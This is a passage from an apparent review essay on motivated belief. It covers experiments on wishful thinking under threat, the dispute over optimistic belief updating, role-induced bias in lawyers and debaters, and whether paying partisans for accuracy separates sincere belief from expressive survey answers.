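Participants identified 72.3% of the safe patterns correctly and 68.6% of the dangerous ones. The gap was about 8 points for the hardest patterns, and too small to be reliable for the easier ones. Three online experiments with 1,054 participants replaced the shock with a loss of money and found gaps of 16.5, 4.3 and 8.5 points. Across all four experiments, participants identified 78.1% of the safe patterns correctly and 69.8% of the threatening ones.

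When there was no threat, people were less accurate than they were on safe patterns but more accurate than on threatening ones, as one would expect if the threat pushed their answers towards "safe". If fear had only made them worse at the task, without making them hopeful, they should have done best with no threat. People may also have given the safe answer because they thought it could prevent a loss. Engelmann and colleagues asked them afterwards what had determined the losses, and the 81% who answered correctly had still shown a gap of 8.3 points.

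Believing that some stripes tilt to the left is unlikely to bring anyone a social reward, so the experiments are strong evidence that comfort alone can bias belief. They also count against the broadest version of the social account, in which emotional needs explain very little self-deception.

The experiments give less support to the idea that people trade comfort against accuracy. Engelmann and colleagues' starting model has the same form as q = p + v/k. In it, v depends on the size of the threat and how anxious the person is, while k depends on how clear the evidence is and how much an accurate answer pays. As the model predicted, the bias grew in all four experiments when the patterns were harder to identify. The predictions about money mostly failed. In the first three experiments, raising the prize for accuracy, from €1 to €20 in one and from 5p to £10 in another, made people concentrate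 harder but didn't reduce the bias. Raising the possible loss from 10p to £5 made them more anxious, but the bias grew by only 2.7 points, which could easily be chance.

Payment did help some people in the fourth experiment, where extra effort could improve their answers. Participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue. Among people who said they sometimes counted the dots, a larger prize reduced the bias. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little bias with either prize.

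Engelmann and colleagues suggest that people can deceive themselves freely up to a certain point and not at all beyond it, and that the clarity of the evidence determines where that point lies. For example, a faint pattern might let people raise their confidence by 10 points and a clear one by 2, however much money depended on the answer. In the simple formula, by contrast, doubling k should always halve the bias. Their suggestion resembles Kunda's view that people believe what they want when they can find a case for it.

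If this is also true of social rewards, Joshi's condition that the evidence be hard to check may matter more than his condition that mistakes have minor consequences. But mistakes in these experiments all cost participants fairly little. Even in the experiment with the largest bias, the bias cost them only about 87p in expected winnings, or ten minutes' pay on the website that recruited them. People might well examine the evidence more carefully if they stood to lose much more.

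### Does a personal stake explain the difference?

One difference between the two lines of research is that bad news means suffering for the participant in the electric shock studies but for a stranger in the leukaemia studies. Perhaps comfort biases people's beliefs about their own future but not about the state of the world.

A fifth experiment shows that having a stake in the answer is not enough to produce wishful thinking. Half of the 600 participants started with £16 and lost 50p whenever one kind of pattern appeared, while the other half gained 50p whenever one kind appeared. Both groups could expect to finish with £8. People facing losses were about 14 points more accurate when the pattern was harmless, which again suggests wishful thinking. People hoping for gains were about 5 points less accurate when the pattern paid them.

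Some of these apparent pessimists may have reported no gain as a hedge, since they could at least win the accuracy bonus if they were right. The effect was small and unreliable among self-described risk-takers, which fits this explanation. But even if some people were hedging, the result still isn't evidence for wishful thinking about gains. Earlier experiments with money mostly used prizes too, and their results were mixed. Kai Barron found no bias in how people revised their chances of winning, and Alexander Coutts found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks.

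The threat of harm therefore seems to matter as well as the personal stake. Bad news about infant mortality may sadden participants, but it doesn't make them anxious about what will happen to them in the next eight seconds. The tasks also differ. Thaler's participants judged which source had sent a written message, while Engelmann's mostly judged something they had glimpsed. Researchers could test whether the personal stake matters by keeping the striped patterns but giving the shock to a stranger. If the bias disappeared, the difference between the tasks could not be the explanation.

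Personal danger doesn't always produce this bias outside the laboratory. Engelmann and colleagues cite work by Marco Islam on people deciding whether to visit a coffee shop during the COVID-19 pandemic. The people in that study distorted their beliefs about the risk to others rather than the risk to themselves. They seem to have done this more to excuse their behavior than to calm their fears.

### The dispute over optimistic updating

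In 2011, Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan reported a similar bias about everyday misfortunes. People estimated their own chance of suffering an event such as a burglary, learned how common it was and then estimated again. They revised their estimates more after good news than after bad. Someone who had said 40% and learned that the average was 30% might come down to 32%, while someone who had said 20% and learned the same average might go up only to 23%.

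Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, asked 32 people to estimate the risk of 80 misfortunes, both for themselves and for the average person. The optimistic bias about their own risk remained under all the statistical controls. When the researchers defined good news as a lower average risk than the participant had expected, the bias about the average person's risk disappeared after they controlled for differences in starting estimates and other factors. This fits the idea that a personal stake matters and agrees with Thaler's results about strangers. However, the sample was small, and the result for the average person depended heavily on controlling for how often people received good or bad news. Without that control, the bias about the average person's risk was borderline.

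Punit Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that the apparent optimism was a statistical artefact. In an invented example, a careful driver thinks that 40% of people will have a certain kind of accident and puts her own risk at 20%. She then learns that the average is really 30%. A researcher who compares this with her own 20% will record it as bad news and expect her estimate to rise. But she has learned that the accident is rarer than she thought. Her original estimates put her odds at 0.25 (0.2/0.8) and the average person's at 0.67 (0.4/0.6), so hers were 0.375 times the average. If she applies the same ratio to the correct average odds of 0.43 (0.3/0.7), her odds fall to 0.16, which is a risk of about 14%. She should therefore lower her estimate, although the researcher will think she ignored bad news.

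Garrett and Sharot had largely dealt with this problem in 2014. They classified news as good or bad by comparing it with each participant's estimate of the average person's risk, and the bias about people's own risk remained.

Shah and colleagues also studied pleasant events. An optimist should respond more on learning that such an event is likelier than expected than on learning that it is less likely, but they found the opposite. That would make sense if people responded more to low numbers, whatever the event. *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, a reply to these critics, attributes their result to two faults in their method and reports optimistic updating for pleasant events as well. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* reports mixed evidence. Healthy participants revised their estimates for unpleasant events by 12.5 points after good news and 8.0 after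 bad, but for pleasant events they revised them by 7.8 points in both cases. This difference between the two kinds of event was not statistically reliable.

*Optimism where there is none* (Burton, Harris and colleagues, 2022) reported uneven updating about events that people regard as neutral. If people update unevenly even when they have nothing to hope for or fear, the method may be creating the pattern. *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* (Garrett and Sharot, 2023) found no such effect among 100 people asked about events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks.

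Garrett and Sharot attribute the earlier result partly to changes in the answer scale and in how common the events were. If an event happens to 10% of people, a guess can be 90 points too high but only 10 points too low, so errors in the two directions aren't comparable. They avoided this problem by using events with rates between 10% and 70% and accepting only answers between 3% and 77%.

A re-examination of the data from Burton and colleagues' four experiments gave results that varied with the measure used. In the combined data, one of four measures still showed clearly uneven updating, and the other three came close to statistical significance (p = 0.06 or 0.07). FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Optimism where there is none*, lists only one replication. It is by Garrett and Sharot, who have defended optimistic updating throughout the dispute, so a replication by researchers on neither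 side would be more persuasive.

If the bias is real, people may be applying different standards of proof. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* explains that they may ask "*Can* I believe this?" of welcome news and "*Must* I believe this?" of unwelcome news. But the case that comfort can bias belief doesn't depend on whether this bias is real. In the experiments with shocks and losses, participants only had to say what they saw, so the problem of how a careful driver should interpret an average doesn't arise.

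### Unpleasant beliefs that partisans favour

Partisans often believe distressing things, for example that crime is soaring, that the country is in decline or that powerful people are mistreating their group. If they wanted only to feel good about the world, they should be reluctant to believe these things. The press secretary theory predicts that they will lean towards such beliefs when doing so helps their party's case.

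Several topics in Thaler's first study have a gloomy answer that suits one party. Democrats have a political reason to believe that racial discrimination in hiring is severe and that few poor Americans move up the income scale. Republicans have a political reason to believe that crime rose under Barack Obama and that refugees increase violent crime.

Thaler found that partisans, on average, trusted party-friendly news more than unfriendly news on both racial discrimination and income mobility. A general preference for cheerful news can't explain this. On racial discrimination, the cheerful message suits Republicans, but about 70% of the partisans in the study supported the Democrats. If everyone trusted the cheerful message 9 points more, Republican supporters would trust party-friendly news 9 points more than unfriendly news, and Democratic supporters would trust it 9 points less. The average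 gap would be 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 9 = −3.6 points. But the positive gap Thaler found is an average across both parties, so it doesn't show how strongly Democrats themselves leaned towards the gloomy answers.

His good-news study makes a more direct comparison, because some questions varied how good the news was for people separately from which party it suited. For a Republican, slow wage growth under Obama would be bad for workers but useful in an argument. Participants trusted news 5.4 points more when it suited their party, but only 0.2 points more when it was good for people in general. If these effects add together, partisans trusted bad news that suited their party about as much as good news that did. This is some of the best evidence for the social account, but there are at least three other ways to explain it.

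Fear is one possible reason people believe bad news. Frightened people may be unable to stop thinking about a threat, or may prefer a false alarm to a missed danger. But fear should have this effect whichever party the news favours, and Thaler found no general tendency to believe bad news. On topics not obviously tied to a party, participants leaned slightly towards bad news about deaths in armed conflict and slightly towards good news about infant mortality, but neither result was reliable. In Engelmann's experiments, anxious people leaned towards the reassuring answer.

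The participants could do nothing about the shock, though, and the orchard experiment that Rigoli cites suggests that fear might push people towards alarm when they can act on the danger. Fear may well explain why a parent overestimates the risk of burglary and buys a better lock. It is a weaker explanation for beliefs about national statistics, which one person can hardly affect.

Supporters of the two parties might still fear different things because they live different lives. If so, the direction of the bias should depend on characteristics such as race, gender and income as well as on party. In Thaler's political study, none of the other characteristics made a reliable difference once he controlled for party preference.

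The news people see is probably a better explanation for many gloomy beliefs. Williams cites simulations in which groups come to disagree sharply even though their members want only the truth. A woman who watches a murder report every evening may overestimate the murder rate without wanting it to be high.

But her viewing should already have influenced her first guess in Thaler's experiment. Suppose she guesses that there were 80 murders per million people at the end of Obama's presidency, then gets a message saying the answer is higher. She guessed 80 instead of 60 because of the reports she had watched, so they give her no further reason to trust the message.

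This argument fails if she first guessed too quickly and the message then prompted her to remember more reports. Thaler considers whether further thought leads people towards their party's answer. He found that participants spent about the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages (14.6 and 14.8 seconds), which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. News could still account for most of the disagreement between partisans in ordinary life, since an average gap of 9 points in trust is a modest bias and what people see and hear for years could easily matter more.

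The pleasure of being right is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. The simplest version is that people enjoy having their existing opinions confirmed. Thaler's design mostly rules this out, because participants learn that their guess was wrong whichever message they receive. A Democrat who guessed how much employers discriminate learns that they discriminate either more or less than she guessed. But learning that they discriminate more may still please her, since it suggests that her party was right to take the problem seriously. People in Thaler's survey expected news that favored a party to make its supporters happier, just as they expected good news to make people happier.

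A belief can be distressing in one way and satisfying in another. A Republican who believes that murders have increased may be sorry about the murders and pleased that Obama looks bad. The same is true of beliefs about victimhood. Thinking that most journalists support the other party is irritating, but it makes a defeat less embarrassing and gives a supporter an easy answer to criticism. If the satisfaction outweighs the distress, the belief is pleasant overall and the wishful-thinking account can explain it.

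That defence changes the wishful-thinking account so that people lean towards beliefs that vindicate their side, instead of beliefs in a safer or happier world. It also has to explain why a small victory for a party biases people when the survival of sick children doesn't. On the social account, people may have learned from their allies' reactions to enjoy such victories. But someone might also care about a party privately, as many people care about a football team.

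Researchers could separate the effect of approval from that of vindication by telling a random half of Republican participants that other Republicans now consider talk of rising crime bad for the party's image. News that murders rose under Obama would vindicate these participants' earlier warnings as much as before, but believing it would no longer please their allies. If they trusted the news less than the other half did, that would suggest that approval matters. If both halves trusted it equally, the pleasure of being right would look more important, though habits learned from years of approval might also explain the result if they had not yet faded.

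## Whether social incentives change private belief or only what people say

Suppose the Republicans who learned that talk of rising crime embarrassed their party said they trusted the news less. This would support the social account only if they had changed their minds. They might instead have kept their opinion and engaged in expressive responding, which means giving a survey answer that shows support for one's side without believing it.

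Researchers have two main ways to test whether social incentives change private belief or only what people say. They can give people a reason to argue for a side chosen at random, then pay them for accurate estimates. Or they can pay partisans who already disagree for accurate answers and see how much of the disagreement remains.

### Taking sides in a lawsuit

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, asked pairs of people to settle a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. The motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from the driver. Both participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas. They estimated what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement, and guessed how much a judge who had read the same pages had awarded. A guess within $5,000 of the actual award, $30,560, earned a $1 bonus. The pair then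 had 30 minutes to reach an agreement, and paid legal fees for every five minutes without one.

*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes an experiment that varied when people learned which side they were on. Some knew before they read the testimony, while others found out only after reading it and making their estimates. Everyone knew their side by the time they bargained and had the same reasons to bluff, so bluffing can't explain any difference in how often they settled. Pairs who knew their sides while reading settled less often, which suggests that they had come to see the case differently.

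Their estimates were also further apart. Reviewing such experiments in *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) put the effect at 1.09 standard deviations for the fair settlement and 0.93 for the judge's award, both very large, from a sample of 94. When Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, they found effects of 0.65 and 0.39. Knowing one's role early again made settlement less likely, but by much less, and a Bayesian comparison with the original result favoured the hypothesis of no effect on settlement. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication a success. The bias in judgement is probably real, but the original experiment probably overstated it.

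*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports a later experiment on the same lawsuit with 98 business students, who all knew their roles from the start. Plaintiffs expected the judge to award $21,783 more than defendants did. When the researchers asked students to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap fell to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. The students could apparently see the other side's points once they looked for them, which is consistent with their role having biased their search for evidence.

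The instructions may also have helped by warning plaintiffs that awards are often lower than plaintiffs expect, and defendants that awards are often higher than defendants expect. That warning alone might have led a sensible student to adjust her guess. But the same researchers had found earlier that telling people about the bias made no difference, because people expected their opponents to have it and thought they were immune themselves.

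None of this separates advocacy from wishful thinking, because a plaintiff who expects a large award has both a better case to argue and more money to look forward to. Babcock and colleagues cite an experiment by Messick and Sentis in which people judged fair pay without having to persuade anyone. Participants heard that one person had earned $25 for seven hours' work, and said how much someone who had worked ten hours should get. On average, they suggested $35.24 if they had worked the ten hours themselves and $30.29 if the other person had. Having money at stake may therefore bias judgement even without an opponent.

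### Debaters who don't choose their side

Competitive debating gives people a stronger motive to argue for a side and removes most of the financial incentive. Schwardmann and colleagues studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two in person in 2019 and two online during the pandemic. The organisers announce a motion, such as one regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, and randomly assign each team to support or oppose it. Debaters then have 15 minutes to prepare, without doing any research.

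The random assignment is public, so debaters know that being given a side is not evidence for it. This avoids a flaw in many laboratory studies, where participants told to defend a claim may suspect that the experimenter chose it because it is true.

Just before each debate, the researchers asked for three things:

- the probability that a relevant factual statement was true, for example that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK;
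- the probability that teams supporting the motion would win most of the debates taking place in other rooms;
- how to divide up to €10 between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

The second question measures confidence in a position and leaves out confidence in one's own speaking, since the debater's own room doesn't count.

Supporters and opponents had the same factual beliefs at the start of the tournament. After 15 minutes of preparation, supporters rated facts that helped the motion as 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than opponents did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that their side would win elsewhere. Each effect is about a quarter of a standard deviation. There was no reliable difference in charitable giving before the debate, but a small one appeared afterwards.

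Hearing the other side for an hour did not close the gaps. Debaters left with more arguments for the opposing position than they had brought, so they had been listening, but the gap in factual beliefs was still 5.1 points and the gap in confidence 7.9. When the researchers repeated some factual questions on the second day of the online tournaments, the gap was still about 80% as large as it had been right after the debates.

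### How well payment reveals belief

Schwardmann and colleagues paid for the first two answers with a lottery. If r is the probability a debater reports, as a fraction, and R is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, her chance of winning the prize is

w = 1 − (R − r)²

Under this rule, debaters have the best chance of winning the prize if they report what they believe. A debater who privately thinks a statement is 60% likely to be true, and reports 60%, has a 0.6 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6²) = 76% chance of winning. If she reports 70% to support her side, her chance falls to 75%. At the first two tournaments, where the prize was €30, this exaggeration would cost her 30 cents on average if the organisers picked that answer for payment.

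The scoring rule punishes large exaggerations much more than small ones, because the penalty is the square of the distance from a debater's real belief. A gap of 7 points between the sides could arise if everyone shaded their answers by 3.5 points toward their own side. That would lower each person's chance of winning by only 0.035², or about an eighth of a percentage point, which is worth 6 cents on a €50 prize. At the online tournaments, the researchers randomly varied the prize between €5 and €50. The larger prize had no clear effect on bias in factual beliefs, and the fall in overconfidence was too uncertain to count as evidence. Many of the debaters may have had too little at stake to try to answer accurately, so these results don't show that they were unable to.

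The better reason to think the debaters were sincere is that they had little to gain from pretending. Adjudicators scored the speeches, and the survey answers didn't affect the result. A debater who wanted the researchers to think she was loyal to her side would also have had little reason to report more arguments for her opponents after the debate than before it. Only 19% of debaters guessed what the study was about, and excluding them did not weaken the results.

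Biased preparation explains part of the change. Debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and this imbalance accounted for 44% of the effect on confidence but only 14% of the effect on factual beliefs. More experienced debaters were less biased about facts than less experienced ones (4.1 points versus 10.0), but just as overconfident about their side's chances.

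### Persuading employers and representing clients

Two of the three researchers had earlier tested the same idea about people's opinions of themselves. They gave 288 participants an intelligence test and told half of them that they could earn €15 by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of a group of four, with a financial incentive to be honest. Those who expected to persuade someone gave an average estimate of 62.0%, and the others gave 57.8%. This difference was not statistically significant when one unusually modest participant was excluded, but a second experiment with 400 people found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%. Across both experiments, the effect was about 0.31 standard deviations.

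The researchers also gave participants partly random feedback and used it to measure the benefit of confidence. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised an employer's estimate of the person by about a third of a point. The researchers tested other explanations, such as the pleasure of expecting a good result or a wish to avoid guilt about lying, and found no support for them. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the lawsuit that the prospect of persuading someone, and not comfort, can bias belief. *Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2020), in which people had to persuade in writing, found a smaller effect. Participants raised their estimates of their own scores by about two-thirds of a question out of 31, or 0.11 standard deviations.

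Lawyers are taught to argue for a client without being persuaded by their own case. Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020), in *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*, tested whether they can. In ten experiments with 3,104 Americans, offering people a reward for defending someone changed what they believed about that person's character, guilt and deserved punishment, even when the researchers also paid for true beliefs. Eight experiments used online workers and two used professional lawyers, who showed the bias too. According to Melnikoff's *Reporting Summary* (2020), participants answered on a computer with no experimenter present, so they were not performing for anyone in the room. The researchers chose samples large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect that explained only 1.5% of the variation in answers. Samples that large can reveal a bias too small to matter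 much in practice, so finding a bias in lawyers doesn't show that it is large.

The change happens quickly. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) found that law students' predictions favoured their randomly assigned side within 40 minutes. Reminding them that prediction requires a more neutral view than advocacy didn't reduce this bias. Listing weaknesses did help the business students, perhaps because it made them look for evidence they had missed, whereas a reminder to be neutral gives people nothing new to consider.

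It is less clear that believing one's own case makes one a better advocate. Debaters whose beliefs happened to suit their side before the tournament received slightly higher marks, but the result was only marginally significant. *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype and Should They?* reports the opposite pattern from three American law schools' moot courts, in which students argue imaginary cases. Students overwhelmingly thought the law favoured the side they had drawn, and their writing instructors rated the overconfident ones as worse advocates. Perhaps adjudicators listening to a speech reward conviction, while instructors reading a brief notice the objections it fails to answer. It may also be that weak students both write poor briefs and overrate them. Trivers's theory requires belief to help persuasion often enough to outweigh its disadvantages, and these results don't establish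 that it does outside the laboratory.

### From winning an argument to keeping friends

These experiments are good evidence that an advocacy goal can change private belief, as Williams's press secretary theory requires. They also avoid the problem of prior beliefs, because participants were randomly assigned to a side.

A role may bias judgement without giving people a motive. Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, distinguish two ways this bias could arise. A prosecutor might want the defendant to be guilty, or she might simply start from the prosecution's version of events and interpret ambiguous evidence as fitting it. When evidence is mixed, people tend to settle on one coherent story, whatever they want to be true, and a role may determine which story they try first. Engel and Glockner found that people in a role were biased even when they had strong incentives to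 judge neutrally, which suggests that this second process accounts for some of the bias. This explanation resembles Kunda's suggestion that a motive may only determine which question people ask themselves.

Signalling loyalty differs from advocacy in ways the experiments did not test. Debate adjudicators don't care what the speakers really think, whereas Funkhouser and Joshi describe groups that reward members for what they actually believe. A resident who never speaks at a public meeting could still gain by believing the water is safe, if her friends would notice her doubts. She wouldn't need to prepare a case, so the biased preparation that partly explains the debaters' beliefs might not happen.

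The beliefs also differ. Few debaters would have had a firm opinion about the percentage of British respondents who disliked the Schengen Area, and shifting a few points on such a question is very different from sincerely accepting something that outsiders find absurd. The rewards in a tournament also last only two days. Schwardmann and colleagues leave open the effect of lasting goals, such as those that come from belonging to a party.

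A test of loyalty would vary what the audience wants people to believe, without asking them to argue for it, then measure their beliefs in private and pay them for accuracy. Some older research on communication meets some of these conditions. In 1978, Tory Higgins and William Rholes asked students to describe a man to a listener who supposedly liked or disliked him. The students slanted their descriptions to suit the listener, and their memories and impressions of the man later showed the same slant. Students who expected to write a description but never wrote one did not show it. In 2005, Gerald Echterhoff, Higgins and Stephan Groll found that German students slanted their descriptions for both German and Turkish listeners, but their memories later showed the slant only when the listener was German.

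The second result suggests that it matters whose approval people seek, and that people don't come to believe something just because they said it to please an audience. But participants in these studies weren't paid for accuracy. A listener's opinion is also information, because someone who knows a man and dislikes him may have a good reason. If the students trusted other Germans more as judges of character, they could have been influenced by those listeners without wanting their approval. The result therefore suggests that group loyalty plays a role, but it doesn't show that approval can change a belief about a matter of fact.

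### Answers people don't believe

Surveys of partisans have the opposite weakness. The loyalty is real and often lifelong, but the answers may not be sincere.

Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks found a clear case of insincerity. They began a survey of 1,388 Americans two days after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, while the White House was insisting that the crowd had been the largest ever. The survey included unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Trump's inauguration and at Barack Obama's in 2009. Half of the participants had to match each photograph to its event, and about 41% of Trump voters got it wrong, compared with 8% of Clinton voters. Many of those Trump voters may have been sincere, because someone who had heard that Trump's crowd was bigger and didn't recognise the pictures would choose the fuller one.

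The other half only had to say which photograph contained more people. The answer was obvious, since one crowd filled the National Mall and the other left large areas empty. Yet 15% of Trump voters chose the emptier picture, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of people who hadn't voted. Most likely, they recognised the controversy and took the chance to support Trump, rather than seeing more people in it. Robert Ross and Neil Levy later repeated and extended the study, and also found this kind of expressive responding among Trump's supporters.

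About 12 or 13 percentage points of the wrong-answer rate among Trump voters therefore seem to reflect displays of loyalty. The rate may differ for other questions. To display loyalty here, people had to deny what was on the screen, which may have deterred some of them, but the quarrel was also unusually public and the loyal answer was easy to identify. On a question about the inflation rate, more people might be willing to distort their answers slightly, or fewer might know which answer helps their party.

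### Paying partisans to be accurate

Where the truth is less obvious, researchers can look for answers given for display by paying people to answer correctly. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber asked Democrats and Republicans about topics such as changes in unemployment and casualties in Iraq. Paying for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties' answers by about 55% in one experiment and 60% in another. When the researchers also offered a smaller payment for "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%.

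The payment for "don't know" helps identify guesses. Suppose a question has four possible answers, a correct one earns $1 and "don't know" earns 33 cents. Someone with no idea expects to earn 25 cents by guessing, so he does better to admit it. Someone who is 50% sure of an answer expects 50 cents and should give it. If the original gap was 20 points, paying for correct answers would remove about 12 of them, paying for "don't know" would remove another 4, and about 4 would remain. The 4 points removed by paying for "don't know" appear to come from people who gave their party's answer with little confidence in it.

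In *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015), Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna studied what people say about the economy, which supporters of the president's party usually describe more favourably than opponents do. Encouraging people to be accurate reduced this bias by roughly half. The researchers concluded that many partisans know, or could work out, facts that they don't report without that encouragement.

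Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar (2021) also paid people for correct answers, but let them look for information first. Payment reduced the partisan gap in answers only modestly and did not change where people looked. They preferred sources that suited their party even when a better source might have earned them money. Records of their web browsing showed similar preferences outside the survey. If they had chosen these sources only for show, they should have stopped when doing so could lose them money, and they would have had no reason to read them in private. Peterson and Iyengar therefore think that most of the gap reflects sincere belief. Trust in those sources would explain the choice just as well as wanting to reach a particular conclusion.

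### Guessing what the researcher thinks

Paying people for correct answers can narrow the gap between partisans even when their unpaid answers were sincere, so the reduction does not measure how much of the gap was display. A woman may think the government falsifies its unemployment figures and, without payment, say that unemployment has risen. If she is then offered a dollar for the correct answer and is 95% sure that the researcher will use the official figures, the official answer is worth 95 cents to her on average and her real opinion 5 cents. She gives the official answer, and the researcher wrongly concludes that her first, sincere answer was only cheering for her party.

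This problem is worst where people distrust the authorities that decide what counts as correct, as they often do about election fraud or vaccines. Researchers can reduce it by asking about something both sides can accept as settled. The debaters estimated what a named survey had found, and participants in the lawsuit experiment guessed what one judge had awarded. Someone who thought the survey was biased or the judge was a fool would still have no reason to report anything but her best estimate.

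Payment can also make people think harder. A voter who answers quickly may give the first answer that comes to mind, which is likely to be something he has heard from his own side. If he stops to remember last month's news, he may change his mind. Both answers are sincere, though he gave the second more thought. When respondents think harder or guess what the researcher wants, display looks more common than it is.

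If payments are small, researchers can mistake partisan cheering for belief. Someone who would rather praise her party than earn an extra 50 cents will keep praising it, and the researcher will count her answer as belief. Thaler's check for cheering, which compared first and revised guesses, helps here because it does not depend on the size of the prize.

### Rewarding accuracy and rewarding popularity

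In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, Steve Rathje, Jon Roozenbeek, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden (2023) added a social incentive to this kind of experiment. Across four experiments, they asked 3,364 Americans to judge whether political headlines were true. Some headlines suited Democrats and others suited Republicans. Paying for correct judgements reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mostly because people accepted more true headlines that suited the other party (an effect of 0.47 standard deviations). They had apparently been rejecting accurate news they could recognise, or would have recognised with a little more thought.

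In one experiment, researchers paid some participants to identify headlines that members of their own party would like if they shared them on social media. These participants became worse at telling true headlines from false ones. The experiment is closer than the debating study to the situation the social account describes, because participants were thinking about what would please their allies and nobody had asked them to build a case.

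But no ally saw the answers or rewarded anyone for them. The money came from the researchers, and participants could earn it by predicting other people's tastes without caring about their approval. They had just sorted the headlines by popularity, so they may have carried some of that judgement over to the next question, or paid less attention to accuracy because the task seemed to be about something else. The result shows that thinking about an audience can distort what people say is true. It is harder to tell whether they believed their answers, because these participants weren't paid for accuracy when they judged the headlines.

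Without payment, conservatives were worse than liberals at telling true headlines from false ones. Payment also narrowed this difference by 52% without giving them any new information, so much of it must have come from effort, display or guesses about what the researchers would mark as correct, rather than from knowing less.

### Belief, display and guessing

The figures differ partly because the studies covered different topics, but together they put rough limits on each part of the partisan gap. Paying people for correct answers removes about a third of the gap for headlines, about half for the economy and 55–60% for the facts that Bullock and his colleagues chose. Payment also changes how hard people think and whether they give their own answer or someone else's, so answers given only to show party loyalty probably account for less than half of the gap on most questions. Low-confidence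 guesses account for perhaps another fifth, based on results when "don't know" also earned money. Sincere belief would then account for between a fifth and two-thirds, and its share is likely to be nearer the top of that range when people distrust official sources, because some of them then hide their beliefs to get paid.

These categories overlap, because a guess can be sincere. A man who has no idea whether crime fell last year may reason that his party was in charge, that it is competent, and that crime therefore probably fell. He means what he says, but he would drop the idea as soon as he saw the figures. Because his guess depends on his general opinion of the party, it reflects his trust in the government more than his views on crime.

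Averages also hide differences between people. Williams notes that among citizens who pay little attention to politics, supporters of different parties often disagree surprisingly little about the issues, and their partisanship shows mainly in how they vote and in their dislike of the other side. Many of their survey answers are probably guesses. More engaged partisans know which answer helps their party, so they have more opportunity to show loyalty, but their opinions are also more stable. A survey that mixes the two groups could find that payment halves the gap, even if that average describes neither group well.

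Democrats and Republicans who still give different answers when paid for correct ones may have read different newspapers, and their answers may have nothing to do with approval. The debating study is rare in having measured the effects of assigned sides and existing politics on the same people. Fifteen minutes of preparing to argue an assigned side affected these debaters' factual beliefs more than their existing politics did. Before the debates, those assigned a side gave facts that suited it a probability 7.2 points higher than their opponents did, while the gap between debaters whose politics suited the motion and those whose politics didn't was 4.6 points. After the debates, the gaps were 5.1 and 1.4 points. Politics would probably matter more in the general population, because only about a quarter of these debaters were right-leaning and some motions didn't divide left from right.
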